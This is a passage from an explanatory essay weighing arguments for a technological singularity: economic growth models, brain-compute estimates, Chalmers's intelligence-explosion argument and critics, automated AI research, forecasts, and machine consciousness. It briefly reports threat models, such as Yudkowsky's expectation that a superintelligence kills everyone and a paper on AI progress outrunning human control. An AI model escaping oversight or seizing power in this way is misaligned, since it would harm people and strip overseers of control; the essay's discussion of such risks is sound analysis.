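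DeLong had no records of output for most of the past, so he inferred it from population. His output series is therefore not an independent check on Kremer's population series. Hanson (2000) notes that the oldest population figures, which both Kremer and DeLong used, were given without citing other sources and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. DeLong warned in a piece for Equitable Growth that agreement among different authorities' estimates doesn't make them correct.

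Even if Kremer's figures are accurate, they fit the simple model poorly in the period that matters most. Population grew by 0.07% a year from a base of 7 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, and by 0.06% a year from a base of 170 million between AD 1 and 200. The model predicts that the later rate would be 24 times the earlier one.

Kremer considered whether the compilers' own beliefs had shaped the estimates. He argued that any such bias would work against him, because his main source described population as rising after a great invention and then levelling off. This defends the long-run acceleration fairly well, but it doesn't help to date a singularity, because the date depends on the exact shape of the curve. If Garfinkel is right, the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off change, though Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that this leaves open whether another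 could follow.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper he later published in a journal, William Nordhaus used modern statistics rather than ancient data. He asked what those statistics should look like if computing were about to set off explosive growth.

In economic growth models, whether better computers speed up growth depends on how easily information and machines can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily, firms shift spending towards computers as computers get cheaper, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth speeds up. If they are poor replacements, computers shrink as a share of spending as they get cheaper, and the economy grows only as fast as its scarce inputs allow.

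Nordhaus tested several predictions of the first case. Productivity and wage growth should be accelerating, and capital should be growing faster than output. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock should both be rising. Most of these predictions failed, including the one about productivity. The two about shares held, but the shares were rising so slowly that a singularity was still most of a century away or more.

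These tests are useful because anyone can repeat them with new data. They are weaker evidence about AI because Nordhaus's figures predate today's systems, and capital's share of income can rise for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms.

### Ideas that are getting harder to find

The strongest contrary evidence concerns the second step of Kremer's model, in which each person's contribution to growth stays constant. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this contribution in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

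Moore's law is the best-known case that Bloom and his colleagues studied. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a growth rate of 35% a year. The research effort behind it grew 18-fold over that period, so by the end each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom's team found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

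Growth is research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, so a growth chart alone can't show this decline in productivity. If 1,000 researchers produce 2% growth a year, and 13 years later each contributes half as much, it takes 2,000 researchers to keep growth at 2%. Kurzweil attributes steady exponential growth to better tools, but it may have required exponential growth in the number of researchers. Better tools surely helped, but not enough to offset the greater difficulty of the problems.

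Measurement errors are unlikely to explain an 18-fold gap in chips, where progress is comparatively easy to count. Critics can still dispute the measure, because some research aims at quality or variety that growth figures miss, and some of the spending goes into copying rivals.

### How AI labour could restart the loop

Growth can accelerate even as new ideas become harder to find. Growth models represent this difficulty with β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% improvement in technology. The figures from Bloom and his colleagues imply a β of about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the US economy. In Kremer's general model, growth accelerates if λ, the return to extra researchers, is larger than β multiplied by land's share of output. With a β of 3 and Kremer's example land share of a tenth, that product is 0.3, so growth would accelerate if λ were 1.

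On this account, acceleration ended because richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. Supporters of explosive growth answer that AI would let output increase the number of workers again. If an AI system can do a researcher's job, a company with more money can run more copies, whatever the birth rate. As in Kremer's model, more output pays for more workers, who find ideas that raise output further, but adding workers takes only as long as building a data centre, rather than raising a child. Sandberg also describes models in which the combined feedback from past inventions and capital is enough for a singularity even with a fixed population.

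A shorter loop, in which AI systems improve AI software without feedback from investment, accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Li and colleagues use central estimates from a 2026 analysis by Chan and colleagues, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which would meet this condition. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles research output, whereas Jones's original model assumed that researchers partly duplicate each other's work. With a λ of 1 and the same β, the condition would narrowly fail. Ord adds that such a model describes a "labour explosion", because the machines become cheaper to run and more numerous without necessarily becoming smarter.

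The main objection is that some tasks will resist automation and hold back the rest. Suppose an economy needs all its tasks and can only partly make up for a shortage of one with more of another. In a standard case, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, making a group of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), where s is the group's original share of costs. If AI does this for tasks that make up a third of costs, output rises by half, an enormous but one-time gain. Explosive growth requires automation to keep spreading towards 100% of tasks, including physical work such as running experiments and building factories.

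By 2026, economists had not settled whether AI would lead to explosive growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews work by Jones that contrasts explosive futures with ones limited by bottlenecks, and work by Tom Davidson on the demanding conditions under which automated AI research leads to explosive growth. In both accounts, the outcome depends on how well machines can replace the remaining inputs, which was also the central issue for Nordhaus.

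*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) builds growth scenarios from widely differing forecasts. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth for ten years. At the high end, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. From a baseline of about 2%, the economy would double in 32 years with Acemoglu's increase and in under three years at Aschenbrenner's 30%.

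Productivity statistics are still far closer to Acemoglu's figure. US output per hour has grown by about 2% a year since the late 1940s. It grew by nearly 3% in 2024, which is fast for recent decades but ordinary for the 1950s and 1960s. Supporters can reply that a new general-purpose technology often requires years of reorganisation and training before measured productivity rises, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. The J-curve makes low figures weak evidence against a later boom, but it can't show that one is coming.

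Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion without an economic one beforehand. He mainly expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, neither Nordhaus's tests nor any other economic statistic would give a warning.

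## From fast computers to machines that outthink people

If economic statistics can't show whether machines are about to outthink people, the evidence has to come from computers and brains. Premise 3 is that computing will reach the capacity of the human brain and that the software will follow. Premise 4 is that machines beyond human level will then drive progress too fast for people to keep up.

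### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second comes from counting the brain's neurons and connections. He treats each signal crossing a connection as one calculation, and thinks most of the complexity inside a neuron keeps the cell alive rather than processing information. If an accurate model of a connection needed 100 operations per signal, his estimate would be 100 times too low.

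In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, whose detection of edges and motion engineers had already reproduced. He estimated that the retina does this for about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴. This method avoids guessing which details of a neuron matter, but it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per unit of volume as the retina.

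Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared several estimation methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One uses physics to set an upper bound. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, with less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

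At the end of 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chips could perform 8.8 × 10¹³ operations per second (at 16 bits). The last column of the table is based on this figure and the assumption that it doubles every 1.7 years. It also counts instructions, calculations and operations as equivalent, which is only roughly true.

| Estimate | Operations per second | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 2026 |
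| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | about 2032 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2039 |
| Carlsmith, almost certainly enough | 10²¹ | about 2066 |

The dates are much closer together than the estimates because, under exponential growth, multiplying the estimate by a given factor adds a fixed number of years to the date. If computing per dollar doubles every D years, an estimate that is too low by a factor of F makes the predicted date D × log₂F years too early. A tenfold error shifts the date by about 3.3D years.

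| Brain needs more computing by | Delay under Kurzweil's 2001 formula | Delay if doubling takes 16 months | Delay if doubling takes 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 times | 9 years | 13 years | 17 years |
| 1 million times | 16 years | 27 years | 34 years |

So Kurzweil was right that even large errors in the estimate move the date by relatively few years. This defence is weaker at today's slower pace of growth, and it fails if growth stops before the hardware reaches the brain's level.

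All these figures cover only the computation needed to run a mind that already exists, but building one takes computation too. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times as many, 2 × 10²⁵, to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. GPT-4 could supply more facts than any person but could not have done most people's jobs. Kurzweil never claimed that hardware was sufficient, and he called the software "even more salient".

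### The genome argument

Kurzweil thought the "most compelling scenario" for obtaining the software was to reverse-engineer the brain and copy its design. Critics answered that the brain is far too complicated to reverse-engineer within a few decades. He replied that the design must be fairly small because it fits in the genome.

The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which takes two bits, for a total of about 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and one short sequence appears hundreds of thousands of times. Kurzweil's estimate of the genome's compressed size is 23 million bytes in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* and 30 to 100 million in his later *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and listing them would take about a million times as much information as the genome holds. The genome therefore can't specify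 each connection. It specifies processes that begin with random wiring and organise themselves, and experience completes the wiring.

In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked this reasoning after press reports suggested that Kurzweil planned to work out how the brain works from DNA. Kurzweil denied this in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*. He expected to learn the brain's principles from studies of single neurons, scans of connections and many other sources, and used the genome only to set an upper limit on how much design there is to discover. Myers (2010) answered in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that exponential growth was still Kurzweil's only reason for naming a date.

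An anonymous Slashdot commenter made the better objection that the number of bytes needed to describe a design depends on the machinery that reads it. A genome produces nothing without a living cell, which already contains the machinery to copy DNA, build proteins and respond to its neighbours. Anyone who wanted to grow a brain in a computer from 50 million bytes would first have to program all that chemistry.

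Language models support, on a small scale, Kurzweil's claim that a compact design can grow into something vastly more complicated. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT defines and trains one in about 600 lines of code, and the trained model contains more than 100 million numbers that nobody wrote by hand. But the 600 lines depend on PyTorch, a software library more than a thousand times as long, which a programmer who had only those lines would have to write first.

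A short design can also be very hard to find. Fifty million bytes are 400 million bits, and there are 2 to the power of 400 million strings of that length. The genome argument is a good answer to the claim that each of the brain's 100 trillion connections needs its own explanation, but it doesn't help predict when the design will be found.

### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later funded a large brain-research institute, made the opposite case with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these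 was likely by 2045.

Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their central passage, which says that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. Duplicating a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because a scan shows the parts but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their analogy that a complete anatomy of a bird would not be enough to simulate flight. As for building an equivalent from scratch, they thought AI research was progressing too slowly and would face the same brake.

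AI Impacts points out that the article offers no measure of progress in either field. Even if work is slow and much remains to be done, one can't tell whether it will take 30 years or 300 without some estimate of how slow and how much.

Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. He again used the genome to argue that the brain's design must be limited, and added that the brain repeats a few circuit patterns an enormous number of times, so understanding one pattern would explain much of the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected the assumption, mostly shared by Kurzweil and Allen, that machine intelligence must wait for a theory of the brain. He argued that people can scan, model and simulate a system without understanding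 it.

Fifteen years later, large language models have proved both sides partly wrong. Engineers make these models by training a network to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then training it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody designs the models' inner workings, and researchers still understand only parts of them. Yet the models now write software and solve research-level problems in mathematics. Allen and Greaves were wrong to be so confident that AI built from scratch would progress slowly. Cannon was right that understanding wasn't necessary, although the successful systems came from training on text, not from scanning brains.

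The complexity brake argument has proved more accurate about neuroscience itself. Kurzweil expected researchers to have fully reverse-engineered the brain by 2029, and they are still far from doing so.

But Kurzweil had also mentioned another route in 2001. He described training massive neural networks to understand language, and predicted that computers would be able to read by the second decade of the century. People could then have them read all the world's literature. AI companies did something close to this, slightly later than he predicted. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 may yet come true, but it would do so by the route he thought less promising, so it would not be evidence that brain science has been advancing exponentially.

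Language models also show diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's prediction error falls by only about 11% for each tenfold increase in training computation. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. Companies have kept improving their models by spending more money and finding methods that need less computation, and small reductions in error have often brought large gains in capability.

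### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Even a machine that matched people would leave premise 4 open. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful argument for it in a long article that turned Good's paragraph about ultraintelligent machines into explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

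1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead would be a defeater. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers claimed much less than Kurzweil did. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He considered software a much bigger obstacle than hardware.

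He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate any machine closely enough, and that an emulated brain would behave intelligently. He adds that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. He judges intelligence only by behaviour here, which sets aside whether the machine would be conscious.

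The second premise depends on how people first reach AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent people. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning method or train for longer. The second premise is the safest step in the argument now that machine learning is the leading route to AI. Kurzweil supports the premise differently, arguing that a machine that matched people in general ability would already exceed them in speed and memory, because computers can copy what they learn to one another in seconds and are much faster than neurons.

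The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Chalmers argues that if people build a machine more intelligent than themselves by some amount δ, that machine can build another that is better by at least δ, and so on. If δ is 10%, it takes 49 generations to get from human level to a hundred times human level.

The argument for an intelligence explosion works only if greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In his example of how this might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

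Even with larger first steps, the argument fails if designing more intelligent minds gets harder quickly enough. Suppose that the work needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, that a mind twice as intelligent works twice as fast, and that every generation takes the same time. If people build a machine twice as intelligent as themselves, the next three generations will be 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 times as intelligent as people, and no later generation will reach 4. More copies of each machine, or more time, could allow the extra work to be done. The outcome then depends on both how intelligent each machine is and how fast the supply of machine labour grows.

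Chalmers's argument works even if the thesis holds for only a few dozen generations. He also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It works with any ability if having more of it helps to create systems with still more of it, and programming is an obvious candidate.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but denies that they would then quickly far surpass it. He thinks Chalmers gives almost no evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's example is that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries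 were still available, so it can't show that high returns last. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design a computer, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design one. Both criticisms succeed, so the thesis remains a conjecture.

Thorstad also has general reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas get harder to find, in medicine as well as in chips. For each billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. That is true, but an explosion is still possible if the amount of machine labour grows faster than the problems get harder, and Thorstad acknowledges that many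 models of explosive growth already include the decline.

Another reason is bottlenecks. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Building a chip factory or a power station takes time however clever the designer is. A tenfold speed-up would still be extraordinary by historical standards, so this objection is strong mainly against the most extreme forecasts, such as an intelligence explosion within days.

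Thorstad's most original objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

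Whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go players measure skill in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points always means odds of about ten to one. If a player gains 400 points every decade, their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about ten each decade. Chalmers had conceded that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another, but replied that the scale must match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence.

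Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of ability that grows exponentially and said they had not yet found a plausible one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, now provides a candidate. It reports that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Spending on AI also rose exponentially over those years, so the trend meets Thorstad's challenge but does not show that progress could sustain itself.

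He has a stronger case against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom models the speed of AI progress as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the AI. To get an explosion, he assumes that this difficulty falls as machines improve, and he cites the doubling of computer capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But Bloom's team found that the research effort behind Moore's law grew 18-fold, so difficulty was rising.

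### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Thorstad and Chalmers argued mostly from analogy, because no AI system they could observe did much research. Researchers can now try to measure the feedback directly.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied a case in which the number of chips stays fixed and AI systems improve only their own software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. If it doubles more than once, and AI systems do all the research, each doubling comes sooner than the last. This is the same condition as λ exceeding β in Jones's model. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, consider values from 0.4 to 3.6 for the number of doublings, with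 a central value of 1.2.

| Software doublings per doubling of research | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | 11% less |
| 3.6 | 39% less |

The likely range therefore includes both an explosion and a burst of progress that soon slows. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that such a process would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These judgements are about what follows full automation, not when it will come. They also depend on how heavily research relies on experiments. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips may spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

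Full automation is still some way off. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company has found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress.

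The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35% faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do at least half the work. The index shows rapid automation at one company, but it is poor evidence that an explosion has begun. Cunningham and colleagues also judge the feedback from AI to AI research "not currently strong enough" for an explosion.

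Others expect that to change soon. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote a paper with other researchers on the danger that AI progress could outrun human control. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports their view that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. They based this on extrapolations they called tentative. Such systems would handle much more of the research process than today's do, but someone would still have to choose the projects, and the experiments would still need chips.

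### Kurzweil's dates and other forecasts

The publisher's summary of Kurzweil's 2024 book says he expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s. He expects that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold, which he calls the singularity.

Whether the first date looks early or late depends on what counts as human level.

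| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AGI | 2047 |
| Experts | AGI | 2050 |

The Metaculus rows come from the forecasting website's July 2026 list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The last two come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. The institute's definition is demanding, because AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Its dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. The institute says recent test results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

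In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Three judges must each question the machine and three people, spending two hours with each, and the machine must fool at least two of the judges. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it played a persona in conversations that lasted five minutes. Kurzweil could well win the bet, but a machine that passed might still be unable to do many human jobs.

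The 2045 date is harder to defend, at least on the grounds he first gave for it. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A year's spending of a trillion dollars would then create machine intelligence a billion times as powerful as all human brains in 2005. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, a trillion dollars' worth of AI chips in 2045 will perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations per second. That is about twice the capacity of all human brains, by his estimate in that book, or about 200 times if we allow the hundredfold saving he once claimed for neural networks. To reach a factor of a billion, either hardware progress must speed up enormously or software must make up the difference.

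## Whether a mind needs a biological brain

A machine might outthink every human and still feel nothing. Discussions of machine minds often fail to separate three claims: that a machine can act intelligently, that a machine can be conscious, and that a machine can be a particular person who once had a biological brain. A being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being, as it does when you taste coffee or have a headache. Today's AI systems are already strong evidence for the claim about intelligence. The claim about a particular person raises separate questions about survival. Premise 5 depends on the claim about consciousness, which is much harder to test because nobody needs to assume a machine is conscious to explain what it does.

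### Functionalism and substrate independence

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role. Pain is the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince, complain and avoid the cause. If this is right, the material matters only in whether it can support that role, and a mind could in principle run on silicon. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the term "substrate flexibility" rather than substrate independence, because some materials are surely unsuitable.

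Computational functionalism makes the stronger claim that the job in question is a computation, so any machine that runs the right program has the mind. Kurzweil needs something like this claim when he writes that people will become "software, not hardware".

A machine can copy only a brain's behavior, or it can also copy the process that produces the behavior. Suppose one device stores the product of every pair of five-digit numbers, about eight billion answers, and looks up the one it needs, while another device does long multiplication. They give the same output for every input but use almost entirely different processes. Similarly, a program could imitate someone's conversation without copying anything that happens in that person's brain.

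Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes a system's internal functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. For a brain, the parts would probably be neurons. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they match in all these respects, at a level fine enough to determine their behaviour. Under his principle of organisational invariance, every functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience as that system.

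We can't use Chalmers's principle to determine whether language models are conscious, since they don't match a brain neuron by neuron. The principle is more relevant to brain emulation, but premise 5 also requires that something other than living tissue can have a brain's organisation. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to be organised this way.

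### Replacing a brain piece by piece

In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagines a patient who stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with tiny instruments on the brain. The instruments record how the top layer of cells behaves, and the surgeon writes a program to model it. When the patient presses a button, electrodes let the program take over from those cells. The surgeon adjusts the program until the patient notices no difference, then makes the connection permanent, removes the cells and moves on to the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient is running on a computer, with no interruption in thought along the way.

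The button can't settle whether the patient is still conscious. If the program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, the patient will report no difference whether or not the experience has changed. Chalmers's version tries to close this gap. His first argument concerns "fading qualia", qualia being the felt qualities of experience:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person feels nothing.
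2. A series of small changes connects the person to the isomorph. At each step a chip takes over the job of one more neuron, so the organisation and the behaviour stay the same throughout.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades gradually.
4. Sudden vanishing is implausible. Swapping a single neuron, or even a few molecules, would switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known fundamental law contains such a jump.
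5. Gradual fading is implausible too. Halfway along is someone Chalmers calls Joe, who sits at a basketball game and praises the bright red uniforms while he experiences a tepid pink. Joe is conscious and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences.
6. The silicon isomorph is therefore probably conscious after all.

This argument still allows a silicon brain to see blue where the original saw red. Chalmers's second argument, about "dancing qualia", is meant to rule that out. Suppose engineers replace a brain in ten equal steps, and the experience changes from red to blue along the way. At least one step must make a noticeable difference, because ten unnoticeable changes don't add up to the difference between red and blue. Chalmers imagines installing a silicon version of the tenth replaced in that step in someone's head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip would change how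 an apple looks to that person, who would notice nothing even while staring at it. He finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. He keeps the replaced part small because swapping half a brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change.

Chalmers presents these as arguments about what is plausible, not as proofs. He accepts their surprising consequence that experience would survive even if tiny people took over the neurons' jobs, or if a single clerk did all the work by updating written records, as long as the causal organisation was preserved.

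### Where critics break the chain

According to Seth, the philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question against anyone who thinks consciousness depends on its material. Someone with that view already expects experience to change as the chips go in. The patient need not notice, because a person's experience can change without their being aware of it. Block in effect denies that Joe's case is absurd.

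Relying on Joe's judgement raises a related problem. A sceptic believes that the finished silicon brain says "I see bright red" and is wrong. Joe says the same thing for the same functional reasons, so it is unclear why we should trust him more. Chalmers answers that the silicon brain may have no conscious subject who could be wrong, whereas every rational conscious being we know of can judge its own experience fairly well. He sets aside patients who deny that they are blind, because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. But all the conscious beings we know of have brains made entirely of living cells, so they are poor evidence about Joe.

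Mogensen questions whether fading and vanishing are the only options. He argues that the argument can be resisted if consciousness has vague boundaries and the brain activity behind it has a holistic structure. Intermediate brains could then be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, rather than having a dim experience that they misreport.

The philosopher John Searle accepted in 1992 that the patient's experience might fade, but argued that the patient would notice. The patient would want to cry out about going blind, but would hear themselves calmly say that they see a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle doesn't believe that the chips are thinking. This is a good reply unless thoughts can occur independently of everything that happens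 in the brain.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, whose work Seth draws on, doubt that a chip could do all of a neuron's job. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by diffusing through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. He says that if silicon can't do what neurons do, there are no silicon isomorphs and his principle still holds. He is correct, but defending the principle this way means giving up the part of premise 5 that matters to anyone hoping for a post-biological mind.

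Chalmers thinks the switching experiment is possible in principle, and that its result would be hard to dispute because the subject would report a constant red. But theories on which the experience does change predict the same report, so the report can't show whether it changes. The experiment would be more informative about engineering, because if people behaved normally after surgeons replaced large parts of their brains with chips, Godfrey-Smith and Cao would have to give up much of their case.

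### Searle against Kurzweil

Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, is against computational functionalism. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the symbols, to produce answers that a native speaker could have written, but he understands none of it. A computer running the same program also has only the rules and the shapes of the symbols, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

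In 1999 Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He granted every forecast about computing power for the sake of argument, but said that none was relevant to consciousness. He argued that a simulated brain doesn't produce consciousness, just as a simulated stomach doesn't digest pizza. He added that computation exists only relative to an observer. The changing voltages in a calculator amount to a sum only because people interpret them that way, whereas a person's consciousness doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

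Kurzweil answered the following month in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the man in the room is only the central processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. In the same way, Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons does. He added that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza, and that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain rather than just a simulation. Searle replied that this phrase is ambiguous, because a pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person in the answers it gives but not in the conscious thinking that leads a person to them.

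Searle is right about the ambiguity. An artificial stomach works because it physically breaks down food, which no program can do by itself. Kurzweil also pointed to cochlear implants, which pass real signals to nerves. These devices suggest that new hardware can replace living tissue, but Searle never denied that. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he had compared brains to birds. An aeroplane doesn't need feathers, but it must be able to overcome gravity, and an artificial brain would likewise need the brain's power to cause consciousness.

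Kurzweil has the stronger argument about Searle's Chinese room. The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't prove that the whole system doesn't understand it, since wholes often have properties that their parts lack. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, adds that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of intelligent conversation. Intuitions about someone with a rule book are an unreliable guide to a process on that scale.

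Moravec proposes that a system has an inner life when it attributes beliefs and feelings to itself, as observers attribute them to it. He accepts that the moving particles in a rock would also be conscious under some enormously complicated interpretation. Chalmers's account is less permissive because it requires the parts of a system to affect one another in the right way.

In his reply to the 1990 letter, the biologist John Maynard Smith asked what consciousness depends on if it depends on neither the nature of the brain's units nor their arrangement. Searle could say only that certain processes in the brain cause it, and that most of them are still unknown. No behaviour by a computer could count against his view, because he thinks behaviour is no evidence of consciousness once we know the machine is manipulating symbols, but a discovery about the brain might. If consciousness turned out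 to be best explained by the pattern of signals between neurons alone, Searle would find it much harder to maintain that the pattern is not enough.

### Integrated information theory

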